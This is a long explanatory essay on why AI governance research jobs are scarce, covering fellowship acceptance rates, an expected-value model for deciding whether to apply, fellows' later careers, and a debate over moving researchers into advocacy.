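# The shortage of AI governance research jobs and the career advice that follows from it

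## Why research posts are scarce while employers ask for more people

AI governance research is the study of which laws, standards, institutions and company rules would make the development of advanced AI go well. Researchers at think tanks, nonprofits, universities, AI companies and government agencies work on questions such as which tests a model should pass before release, how states might control the computing power used to train it, and what an international agreement could contain. The profession is small, and a great many people want to join it. Employers turn most of them away, including people with excellent records, yet say they cannot find the staff they need.

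People have argued publicly about this puzzle since 2017, mostly at 80,000 Hours and on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on doing good through their careers and runs a job board. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Much of the evidence therefore concerns jobs in general at employers close to that movement, and AI governance jobs are only one kind.

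AI governance work divides roughly into research, policy implementation and operations. A researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, might study export controls on AI chips. Policy implementation means getting a policy adopted and carried out, in government, politics, companies or nonprofits. Congressional staffers who negotiate the wording of an AI bill do this work, as do advocates, who try to persuade officials, legislators or the public. Operations means keeping an organisation running, through work such as hiring, finance, events and programme management. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, advertised for a *Talent Program Manager* to join the team that runs its three-month fellowship, which is a way into the field and accepts about one applicant in 200.

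In *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, LGlez (2025), an 80,000 Hours adviser, reported complaints from both sides. Applicants ask how employers can be short of talent when every rejection email mentions hundreds of rivals, while some employers ask where all these job seekers are, because they are not applying. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, by a recruiter who had helped to run several dozen hiring rounds for about fifteen organisations, gave much the same picture, with hundreds or thousands of candidates for each role and employers still somewhat unhappy with the pool. The problem also extends beyond mission-driven nonprofits. Munis (2026), in *‘It feels challenging to break through’*, reported that two-thirds of recruiters across the wider economy found qualified people harder to get, even with more applicants. The peculiarities of AI governance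 can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

### Flynn's explanation of 2017

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Carrick Flynn, 2017), an early and detailed answer, attributes the shortage of jobs to the state of the research. Flynn had been the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and managed its programme on AI strategy.

Flynn argued that the field's central questions were not yet in a form that most researchers could work on. They included whether one project or several rivals would develop advanced AI, how arms races start, and how open research should be. The answers depended on one another, and no established discipline had a method for finding them. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for pulling such questions apart until other people can study them, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of someone good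 at it. Flynn, who admitted to having tried this research and failed, said the aptitude seemed rare, only loosely related to other talents, and almost impossible to spot except in someone who had already done such work.

Once someone has disentangled a question, economists, lawyers and political scientists can work on its parts. Their answers should give strategic direction, which should lead to concrete policy recommendations, and those would create a great deal of work for people who can get policies adopted. On this argument, a bottleneck in disentangling questions leaves few jobs at every later stage, however able the candidates are.

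Flynn thought it was too soon to push for most policies because early moves are hard to undo. Nobody could yet say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether a national AI laboratory was a good idea, and it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law one has recently lobbied for. Flynn thought only three or four recommendations were safe enough to make to governments: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments.

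Organisations could also take on few new people. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations posts to fill within months, and it was hard to build research groups without such staff. A reviewer of Flynn's draft noticed that the two problems make each other worse, since the field needed new institutions but could not know which to build until it had answered more of the basic questions.

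Flynn concluded that a large majority of interested people, "even extremely talented people", would not be able to contribute directly for the time being. Flynn advised people with a record of disentangling questions to get in touch, along with experts in a few areas such as Chinese politics, international relations and forecasting. The rest should build up skills and credentials and either look for influential positions, especially in the US federal government, or take operations jobs. If research clarified the questions late and AI advanced quickly, there might be only a short window in which many people had to act at once, and those already in influential positions would be very valuable. Another reviewer warned that highly qualified people who take junior operations posts in the hope of moving into research can create awkward relations at work, a concern Flynn thought plausible.

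A commenter on the post replied that delay also does harm, because less careful people will make recommendations in the meantime and gain influence by being early. China had already published a national AI strategy, and Washington think tanks had begun to hire. Jade Leung, who read the draft, pointed out that Flynn's categories omitted policy research, which sits between grand strategy and passing laws and compares the mechanisms that could put a strategy into effect.

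Leung's missing category looks, in hindsight, like a large part of the field. The current version of 80,000 Hours' guide *AI policy and strategy research* lists developing specific policies first among the forms the research can take. It describes how CSET began studying AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and had researchers ready to testify to Congress once they were. CSET did nearly the opposite of waiting for the foundations. But 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that chose this success story to illustrate a career, and it also passes on a warning from several experts that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Flynn's worry about working on the wrong thing therefore still applies, but the claim that concrete policy work had to stop because of it has held up poorly.

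Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". People still give its advice to enter government, but for a different reason, and readers who get the advice second-hand can easily miss the change. In 2017, the idea was that officials would hold useful positions and wait for researchers to work out what they should do there. The later argument is that enough research exists to act on. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* holds that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Michael Dickens argues similarly in a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, introduced in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, that research reduces risk only when governments and companies adopt its recommendations, and that too few people work on adoption. Someone who doubts that the existing policy ideas are good should find this later argument weak, but might still accept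 Flynn's.

An older 80,000 Hours review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021), is the source of the discouraging claim that a person could hardly enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Todd posted it to the EA Forum on 9 November 2021, but the text describes GovAI as hiring "as of December 2021", so the wording dates from about the end of that year. Todd qualified the claim with "until recently" and added that some leading organisations had begun to recruit junior and mid-career staff as research assistants, analysts and fellows, though mentors and openings remained scarce. The top-30 standard therefore describes the years before 2021 rather than today's bar.

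The review recommended policy positions to people who could not get a research post, saying these positions "could absorb hundreds of people". It still advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works rather than pushing a specific proposal, a milder version of Flynn's advice to be patient.

### Too many applicants and too few of the right ones

By the mid-2020s the debate had shifted from whether the field had work to offer to why so few applicants were getting it. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, described applying for about 25 jobs at organisations in or near the movement, each with hundreds of candidates and one with more than 1,200. In February 2026 Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked the charity why, if the problems are so urgent and neglected and many of these organisations have money, they do not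 create more jobs for the exceptional people who keep applying.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons. Applicants often have great credentials but don't fit the role, which tends to need a particular set of skills and a lot of context. Organisations may also lack the management capacity to take on more people, even when a problem needs them.

Context here means familiarity with the field's arguments, organisations and people. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, describes a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was rejected in the first round, and understood why only after attending an effective altruism conference. According to gergo, the applicant had lacked a sense of what each organisation is trying to do, which risks its staff worry about and how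 they talk about those risks. Lacking context should hurt applicants most in big-picture policy and strategy research and in management, and less in operations or in specialities such as information security.

It is unclear how much of this is substance and how much is belonging to an in-group. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, commented under gergo's post that he cared whether applicants had thought seriously about AI risk, not whether they knew the in-group's language and people. Geoffrey Miller suspected that tests of shared values also screen out older and less left-leaning applicants. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not found his age a handicap. These are individual experiences and do not settle much. But gergo also thinks people can pick up context fairly fast, and if so, an employer with a vacancy could teach it. Few do, which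 makes the second of Barnes's reasons the more important one.

Management capacity is the number of new people an organisation can supervise and use well. A new researcher needs someone, usually a senior researcher with their own work to do, to help them choose a sensible question, read their drafts and notice when the work is going wrong. Past a certain point, another hire does more harm than good, even if the organisation has the money and the applicant is strong. LGlez explains that organisations short of managers therefore advertise for good managers and for people who can do well without one, rather than for bright graduates who would flourish under supervision.

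Nick accepted these facts but disputed the explanation. He argued that a manager with 300 good applicants will take whoever can deliver soonest with the least help, so the insistence on context may be a result of the surplus of applicants. When technology companies felt real urgency during the pandemic, he said, they hired fast and trained people who were not quite ready. He added that if managers are scarce, funders should pay for managers, onboarding and training. Alex Parry argued that employers near the movement are partly responsible for their shortage of managers, because they prefer a couple of years inside the movement to much longer and more responsible experience elsewhere, and so reject the people they say they need. He based this on conversations with mid-career applicants.

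The critics seem right that employers can be picky because there are more applicants than jobs. The pandemic comparison is less convincing. Ian Turner remarked in the same thread that a company with tens of thousands of staff can take more risks on any one hire than a nonprofit with ten. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at charities close to the movement, pointed out that an organisation stops being cost-effective if it hires people faster than it can use them, and that the movement has little experience of growing organisations well. These points don't rebut the proposal to spend more on managers, but they do suggest that the spending would take years to produce junior posts.

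Employers also believe that the best candidate is worth holding out for. A commenter under Ball's post cited a survey of leaders in the movement, with seven respondents by Ball's count, that put the median gap in value between their first and second choice at $50,000 for junior hires and $225,000 for senior ones. Another commenter doubted that hiring is precise enough to find such gaps, because a different person might well come first if the same applicants were tested again with different questions. Even if employers are wrong about the gap, their belief in it could still explain why searches run for months.

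There is a little firmer evidence, from animal advocacy rather than AI governance, that some posts go unfilled. Lauren, a commenter whose organisation advertises animal advocacy jobs, reported on 3,000 adverts from 2021 to 2024. Employers had to repost 18% of the roughly 380 roles that her organisation classed as high impact, against 2.5% of the others. The contrast is partly circular because her definition of high impact included skills already known to be scarce.

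The remaining criticism is that recruitment messages mislead people. Ebenezer Dukakis compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its tacos across the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but people who drove across town and got none will not come back. He suggested that the restaurant keep advertising but say how many tacos it has. Zarosa doubted that anyone can word such a warning about jobs without putting off the few people employers need. Losing those people would harm employers, but vague encouragement harms applicants, who spend months on unpaid tests and forms.

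### What "we need more people" can mean

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that the problem needs more work, that employers have vacancies, and that a given applicant will be hired.

80,000 Hours has mostly argued that the problem needs more people. Its *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, the early guide to which Flynn referred readers, called the subject as important as technical safety research and more neglected. *Working in US AI policy* (2019) said that a significant number of people should build expertise in it. In the thread under Ball's post, Barnes similarly wrote that the problems are short of talent even if the movement is not. All of this could be true in a year with no open posts, because a need becomes a job only when a funder pays for it and an organisation has someone free to manage the new hire.

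It is hard to tell how many vacancies there are. Sam Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, interviewed people who hire in the field and warned that an organisation's interest in a kind of worker did not mean it would soon advertise for one. Other jobs are filled without a public advert. Barnes guessed, in a comment under gergo's post, that this is true of over 80% of senior hires in the movement and something like 20% of junior ones. Candidates can also be hard to find, even when they want to hear from employers. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, described having to ask another organisation for its list of applicants, who had all agreed to share their details, and then search it by hand.

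An applicant's chances of being hired depend on who else applies and how much supervision the applicant would need. An experienced manager who knows the field can mostly trust employers' complaints of a shortage, but a recent graduate with top marks and no research record can learn very little from them about their own chances.

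## Estimating your chances of a research place

The best figures on getting into AI governance research come from fellowships, because some fellowship organisers publish how many people apply. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-length placement under a mentor.

### Current acceptance rates

Two governance programmes each accepted about one in 200 applications in 2025, according to their own figures. GovAI (2026) received 18,000 applications for its three-month Seasonal Fellowships and hosted 81 fellows, although the director's note in the same annual report gives the number as 74. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants.

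Technical and mixed programmes are less selective. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for both technical and policy projects, typically accepts around 3% of applicants. MATS, a technical programme, accepted 33% in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

| Programme | Field | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
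|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | Governance | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| GovAI, 2025 | Governance | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
| IAPS, 2025 | Governance | over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% |
| Pivotal, 2026 | Governance and technical | – | about 25 per cohort | about 3% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | Mostly technical | – | – | 4.3% |

Applicants to GovAI or IAPS who rely on the acceptance rate of about 3% given for AI safety fellowships will overestimate the average odds roughly sixfold. Part of the gap probably comes from who can apply. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, applicants need neither technical expertise nor policy experience and can work remotely from many countries, whereas MATS sets a coding test. GovAI also counts applications rather than people, so anyone who applied to all three of its 2025 cohorts may appear three times.

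The number of places is growing quickly. GovAI expects to host around 100 fellows in 2026. IAPS had 12 in its first cohort in 2024 and planned to take up to 45 in spring 2027. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Its staff guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed roughly constant for two years because capacity had grown with interest. GovAI's figures fit that guess, since its places more than doubled while applications nearly doubled, but MATS's figures don't, at least over the longer period.

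Permanent posts are much scarcer than fellowships. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025 and hoped to grow by another 25 to 50% in 2026, or four to nine people. GovAI also planned to support 18 to 20 Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions. It has kept some former scholars on as permanent researchers.

The total number of governance fellowships is much harder to estimate. In late April 2026, for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek gathered every post and document she could find from about the previous three years on hiring and training in AI safety. She left out some that seemed unreliable, outdated or redundant, and also drew on conversations with people in the field, including five interviews with senior operations staff. She counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Her best guess was that a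 number in the mid-hundreds finish them each year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for technical research programmes in 2026.

Żurek acknowledged that the evidence is thin. She had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS. She found "close to zero" public information on what governance employers need, and the most comprehensive post she found was Clarke's from 2023. Nobody outside these organisations can therefore say with much confidence how many research jobs there are for the several hundred people who finish governance fellowships each year.

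At least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, according to research that Żurek had not yet published. She suggested that these fellowships may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements, but a place can also stay empty because no strong applicant suited a particular supervisor. At IAPS, mentors make the final decision about whom they work with, and cohort size depends on the applicant pool.

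### Whether a long shot is worth the time

Low acceptance rates might put off people who ought to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* answers this worry with a simple model that treats an application as a bet:

Expected value = p × (stipend − income forgone + intangible value) + value of information − cost of applying

Here p is the applicant's own chance of a place, and income forgone is what they would otherwise earn during the fellowship. The intangible value is the value in pounds of everything except money, such as contacts, career benefits and the good the work might do. Pivotal sets the value of information, meaning what someone learns by applying, at £10. The cost of applying is the hours it takes multiplied by what an hour is worth to the applicant.

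Pivotal's first example is a student who thinks they have a 2% chance of getting a place. The application would take four hours, and they value their time at £20 an hour. If accepted, they would receive a stipend of £7,500, give up £3,000 from part-time work, and gain intangible value they put at £8,000. The expected value of applying is 0.02 × (7,500 − 3,000 + 8,000) + 10 − 80 = £180, so they should apply.

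The second example is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting a place, whose alternative is a job that would pay £16,000 over the same period. Their time is worth £60 an hour, and the intangible value is £10,000. A three-hour application gives 0.1 × (7,500 − 16,000 + 10,000) + 10 − 180 = −£20. If they can finish in two hours, the result is +£40.

The professional's result depends almost entirely on a guess at the intangible value of changing career. The three-hour application breaks even if they put that value at £10,200 instead of £10,000, and nobody can estimate it to within 2%. At £20,000, applying is worth £980. The student would still come out £20 ahead with an intangible value of zero, because the stipend is higher than their other earnings.

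The student should worry more about the odds of getting a place and the hours involved. If nothing else changes, they break even when their chance of a place is 0.56%, or about one in 180. At GovAI's overall acceptance rate for 2025, they would lose about £14 on average.

Applications can also take far longer than four hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on MATS without an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors' streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If the student spent 17 hours on the written parts alone, their £180 gain would become an £80 loss. Later applications should be quicker, because yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions and that polished answers can be reused. Pivotal has since shortened its form, which now takes most people under an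 hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor. Only shortlisted applicants do a work task and interviews.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats an offer as binding. Suppose the professional valued the intangibles at only £5,000. The formula gives −£520, but most of that is the loss from leaving a better job, and they could turn the offer down. The most they can lose is the £180 of time, less the value of whatever they learned.

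Pivotal also benefits when more people apply, since it gets a larger pool to choose from while applicants give up their time. It does describe someone who probably shouldn't apply, with a 1% chance, an hourly value of £100, a very good job and doubts about working in AI safety at all. But its closing advice favours applying. Pivotal tells readers to follow their gut and apply if a "don't apply" result feels wrong, but to trust the numbers if they get an "apply" and feel unsure.

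### Why the average rate is a poor guide

Ten independent applications, each with a 3% chance of success, would give a 26% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). At 0.5% each, the chance would be only 5%. Neither figure describes many real applicants, because their applications aren't independent. All ten share the same CV and writing, and often the same weaknesses.

Suppose that a tenth of applicants are strong and have a 25% chance at each programme, while everyone else has a chance of about 0.56%. The average is still 3%. After ten applications, 94% of the strong applicants have at least one offer, against 5% of the rest. Overall, 14% of applicants get an offer, compared with 26% if everyone had a 3% chance at each programme, because the strong applicants get several offers each.

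The discouraged applicant whose remarks had prompted Pivotal's post made a similar argument in the comments. They expected a few applicants to have a significant chance each and most to have almost none, and thought the skew would get worse as more people applied. They also argued that many applicants are already sending out as many applications as they have energy for, so an hour spent on one fellowship takes time from another application rather than from leisure. They added that most applications bring no feedback, so people learn more by applying where they are likely to reach an interview, and that a string of rejections is also demotivating.

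Pivotal's author replied that applicants can allow for most of this when they value their time. Someone who finds applications fun might value an hour at £5, and someone who hates them might value it at £200. The author thought that differences in information value were usually too small to matter, and that what an applicant would do during the months of the fellowship matters far more than a few hours of form-filling. They agreed that applicants should subtract the intangible value of their current work or another job.

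These replies are reasonable, but they mean we can conclude little from the model alone. At £200 an hour, the student's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540. The commenter's point about competing applications also seems right for full-time job-hunters, who are choosing between openings and should start with those where they stand out.

Applicants can judge their chances by comparing themselves with past fellows, as Pivotal suggests. The 28 people in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the US Army and a former senior UNESCO official, but also a second-year undergraduate who had already researched AI policy for the Central African Republic. At least three had previously spent time at GovAI or MATS. Young applicants can clearly succeed, though those who do tend to have specific work to show. The comparison still makes an applicant's chances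 look better than they are, because nobody publishes the profiles of the thousands who were rejected, many of whom may have similar backgrounds to the fellows.

Applicants can learn little from a single rejection. Żurek points out that reviewers with thousands of applications have very little time for each, that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that similar-looking programmes may want different people. Pivotal has found that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's general background. Applicants can learn more from how far they got than from the final decision, since those who reach a work test or an interview have already done better than most applicants.

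### What happens to fellows afterwards

The intangible value in Pivotal's model is mostly better career prospects, so it matters what fellows do next. A year after their fellowship, about 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other areas of AI safety.

Of the twelve fellows in the first IAPS cohort, three had worked on projects for The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, and all three then joined its staff. For them, the fellowship seems to have served as a long job trial. Another fellow went to GovAI, another went to Microsoft, and several continued the government or United Nations work they already had.

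Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, a wider survey, gives a higher figure. It collected 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay described this figure as a rough indication. The survey relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about which jobs counted, and it covered only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. It also included technical work, so its result does not contradict GovAI's 60%.

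Clay also found that 11% of alumni had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 10% for GovAI and about 20% for both ERA, in Cambridge, and Talos, which focuses on European policy. Extensions are also common, and more than half of a recent IAPS cohort stayed on for another four to twelve weeks. It therefore makes sense to budget for more than three months when changing career.

None of this shows that the fellowships caused the careers. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including Talos, ERA and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in US government and think tanks. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results. Talos reported that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had gone on to relevant work, but did so in an appeal for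 donations. The audit did not cover GovAI or IAPS, but GovAI also gives no figure for rejected applicants to compare with its 60%.

Evaluations of programmes need a comparison group because programmes pick people who were likely to do well anyway. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have found another way into the field. To separate a programme's effect from its selection of strong applicants, Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it, by how many in each group worked full time on AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

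Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, rather than to be the only reason they were hired. Kidd also cited a survey in which 78% of those who answered thought it possible or probable that, without MATS, they would never have produced their publication. MATS's side opposed a separate suggestion to admit some applicants by lottery, arguing that even a slightly weaker cohort would be a significant loss if little time remains before very advanced AI. That objection does not apply to the comparison Thomas-Walters proposed, which would use scores that programmes already hold and would not change who gets in.

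The value of a place to an applicant is the difference between their prospects with it and without it, which nobody has measured. If people who narrowly miss out do almost as well by another route, Pivotal's examples overstate the intangible value of a place, and missing out narrowly hurts an applicant's prospects less than the placement rates suggest.

### Testing your fit and knowing when to stop

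Applicants can find out whether they are good at research before they get a research place. 80,000 Hours calls prior research experience the most important qualification for this work, and counts coursework and independent projects towards it. It advises applicants to write a response to existing work on AI policy, or work on a question that has had little attention, then post the result on a blog and ask people whose judgement they respect for feedback. The skills to look for are choosing questions that matter and can be answered, writing clearly for the people who need the answer, making good decisions with limited information, and using criticism from people who disagree.

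80,000 Hours advises against putting much more time into researching alone if the feedback isn't positive "after a month or so" and the work doesn't seem to be progressing. This advice applies only to solo research. Many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work, particularly early on, and might do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme. Being productive only in a close team is a more discouraging sign, because most research is fairly independent.

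This advice sends the people who most need a mentor towards programmes that reject 199 applicants in 200. Jobs in related fields such as security policy or regulation, which 80,000 Hours also recommends, are easier to get, as are places on research-heavy university courses for people already studying. A month is also a short trial for someone with a full-time job, and silence from busy researchers doesn't mean the work is poor. It seems fairer to count finished pieces that a knowledgeable person has read.

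80,000 Hours sets no similar limit on applications, but the made-up pool of strong and weak applicants offers a way to think about one. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of being among the strong applicants should lower it to about 5% after three rejections and to under 1% after ten. Real selection is noisier, and reaching even one final interview should raise the estimate. But an applicant whom ten similar programmes have rejected at the first stage would do better to produce a new piece of work or pursue a different kind of job than to send the same material to an eleventh.

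## Choosing between research, advocacy and operations

Applicants who give up on research jobs often hear that they should try advocacy or operations instead. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe went further, arguing that many people already in research jobs should leave them to become advocates. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a ten-person group that lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws.

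### The case for moving researchers into advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks bad incentives are a bigger problem in AI governance than ignorance. Executives who release a model early collect much of the profit and bear little of the harm if it proves dangerous, and he argues that only political effort will change this. He thinks research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, and that the field should therefore have more advocates than researchers. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025), he complained that the US had about three researchers for every advocate.

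He got this ratio by spending a few hours going through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations he knew. He classified people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" or "fellow" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to 1.

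Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and organisations that mainly recruit people or raise money. He also left out people who want companies to make all the decisions about AI. He excluded CAIP's own staff, whom he expected to need new jobs soon, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Including either of these last two groups doesn't change the ratio of researchers to advocates much. It falls to 3.1 if all ten CAIP staff count as advocates, and rises to 4.0 if Epoch's staff count as researchers and CAIP's are still left out.

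Outsiders can't check the count properly because Green-Lowe has not published his list. Some organisations on it prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risks, and he feared that publication would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list privately to people with a specific question.

Some researchers also do advocacy, and Green-Lowe made a rough adjustment for this. If about 200 researchers each spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, they add the equivalent of ten advocates and subtract the equivalent of 20 researchers. That leaves about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost 3 to 1. But the 10% is a guess. If researchers spent 30% of their time on advocacy and were as effective as the professionals, the ratio would be about 142 to 117.

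He also ranked work by its distance from the government decisions that would change companies' behaviour.

| Level | Kind of work | One of Green-Lowe's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Sending a member of Congress questions to ask at a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the text of a model bill |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about how much computing power should bring a model under a rule |
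| 4 | Theory | Predicting how much AI will raise productivity over ten years |

Work at each level depends on work at the levels above it in the table. An argument about thresholds has no effect unless someone drafts a bill and takes it to Congress. Green-Lowe thinks most of the field should work at level 1 and perhaps 10 to 20% at level 2, but he thinks most governance researchers work at levels 3 and 4. He also found that many politicians lacked basic facts, and informing them required meetings rather than new papers. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

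For researchers who can't or won't switch, he suggests moving one level closer to government, for example by including draft legislation in a paper that would otherwise only comment on a policy. He also challenges anyone who has spent four weeks on a paper to spend eight hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it. That is sensible advice even for people who reject the rest of his argument.

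### Testing the staffing argument

Green-Lowe compares the field to a building site to argue that advocates should outnumber researchers. On a 300-acre site with 1,000 workers, it makes sense for one to survey full-time because a better layout helps everyone else, but if there are only two workers, both should be building. He concludes that the central job should almost always have more staff than the jobs that support it.

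He gives no formula. The toy model below is an illustration added here, with invented numbers, to show what his conclusion depends on. Suppose that N people work in the field, that *a* of them are advocates, and that the rest are researchers. An advocate with no research support produces one unit of useful policy change a year, and each researcher raises every advocate's output by a fraction k. Then:

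Total output = a × (1 + k(N − a))

Output is highest when the number of advocates, a, equals N/2 + 1/(2k), where N is the total staff and k is the fraction by which each researcher raises an advocate's output. If that exceeds N, everyone should be an advocate. Because 1/(2k) is always positive, at least half the staff should be advocates, however much research helps them. With N = 258, the size of Green-Lowe's count, and k = 0.01, which means that 100 researchers double an advocate's output, the best split is 179 advocates and 79 researchers. It produces almost twice as much as the split Green-Lowe found.

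So far, researchers achieve nothing except through advocates. Now suppose that each researcher also produces d units of change directly, by testifying to Congress, briefing officials or later taking a government job:

Total output = a × (1 + k(N − a)) + d × (N − a)

The best number of advocates becomes N/2 + (1 − d)/(2k). If d is greater than 1, a researcher achieves more directly than an advocate with no research support, so the majority should be researchers rather than advocates. With d = 2, the best number of advocates drops from 179 to 79. The split that Green-Lowe criticises, with about 56 advocates, would then produce within 1% of the maximum.

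The arithmetic about support staff therefore can't settle the matter. Green-Lowe's conclusion holds if researchers have little direct effect on policy, and he does call the benefit of academic research indirect.

The model also assumes that a researcher who switches becomes as good an advocate as the existing ones. Green-Lowe himself says the best advocates tend to be extroverts who quickly sense what strangers are feeling, and that few people who choose advanced research are like this. A commenter on his post thought the skills for AI research and political persuasion had very little overlap, although the commenter had technical research in mind. But if researchers have no direct effect, a switch is worthwhile in the model as long as the new advocate is at least about a fifth as effective as an experienced one. That threshold rises to about half at d = 1 and about 85% at d = 2.

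Bad advocacy can also do harm, which the model doesn't account for. Another commenter argued that advocates had worked with the Biden administration because it was in power, and that this alone had turned Republicans against policies that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last, but agreed that advocates should have sought support from both parties. He advises people who can't keep partisanship out of their arguments to avoid public advocacy.

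### How much researchers achieve directly

The most encouraging evidence for researchers comes from CSET, whose staff testified to Congress on export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, CSET's founding director later advised the president on technology and national security. On Green-Lowe's scale, testifying to Congress is about one level from a decision and the director's later job is at level 0, yet both came out of an organisation that mainly does research. But CSET is one successful think tank, so its record shows that d can be high, not what d usually is.

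Some employers expect researchers to do advocacy as part of the job. GovAI tells fellowship applicants to choose its research track if they want to communicate research to policymakers, because "researchers do their own policy engagement". GovAI's *Research Fellow*, an advert for a more senior post, lists informing policymakers among the duties. *Research Scholar* says that some of the most impactful people in that one-year role spent much of their time on other work, such as organising events, managing policy engagement projects or starting organisations. A count based on job titles would class them all as researchers. But GovAI is based in Britain, outside Green-Lowe's count, and a duty listed in a job advert is weak evidence that any official acted differently as a result.

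However, 80,000 Hours reports that experts warn a lot of governance research may prove useless. Results can take years to appear, and even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular paper made a difference or whether the policy was good.

Advocates have the same difficulty. Green-Lowe reports that CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, and that three offices accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. An AI governance grantmaker interviewed for Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that feedback in policy work is so slow and weak that advocates often strongly disagree about which actions helped.

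Nobody has measured what the average researcher or advocate achieves, so Green-Lowe may be right about the field as a whole. I guess that a researcher who publishes general papers and never speaks to an official achieves little, and that one who regularly briefs the people drafting a rule achieves much more. Researchers can at least apply Green-Lowe's test by asking which officials they have spoken to this month and what those officials will now do differently.

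### Whether entry programmes train the wrong people

Christopher Clay, who also ran the survey of fellowship alumni, argued in 2025 that the field gets too few good advocates and managers because its entry programmes select for research. Research fellowships reject over 95% of applicants, so the people who get in are both good at research and keen to do it. They later make up much of the pool from which organisations hire advocates and managers, and so end up in jobs that use their second-best skills. Clay thinks someone at the 94th percentile for research ability, just too low for a fellowship, could easily be at the 99th percentile for government or advocacy work.

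He also thinks the programmes influence what kinds of work people try. Newcomers see a clear path through research fellowships and keep applying, while very few write to organisations to offer other kinds of work. After a selective pre-university programme, Clay had spent six months applying for fellowships without success.

In one example, Clay compared two applicants for a senior job managing people. The first did MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The second has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expected many employers to prefer the first because MATS makes a person look committed to the mission.

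A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would also choose the first applicant, but for a different reason. They could train a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not teach a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. They found that committed candidates could easily show their commitment, and had hired several people who looked less aligned with effective altruism than either of Clay's applicants. A former civil servant agreed that technical people can learn to lead, and said that when they taught maths to a non-technical group at an effective altruism organisation, everyone dropped out.

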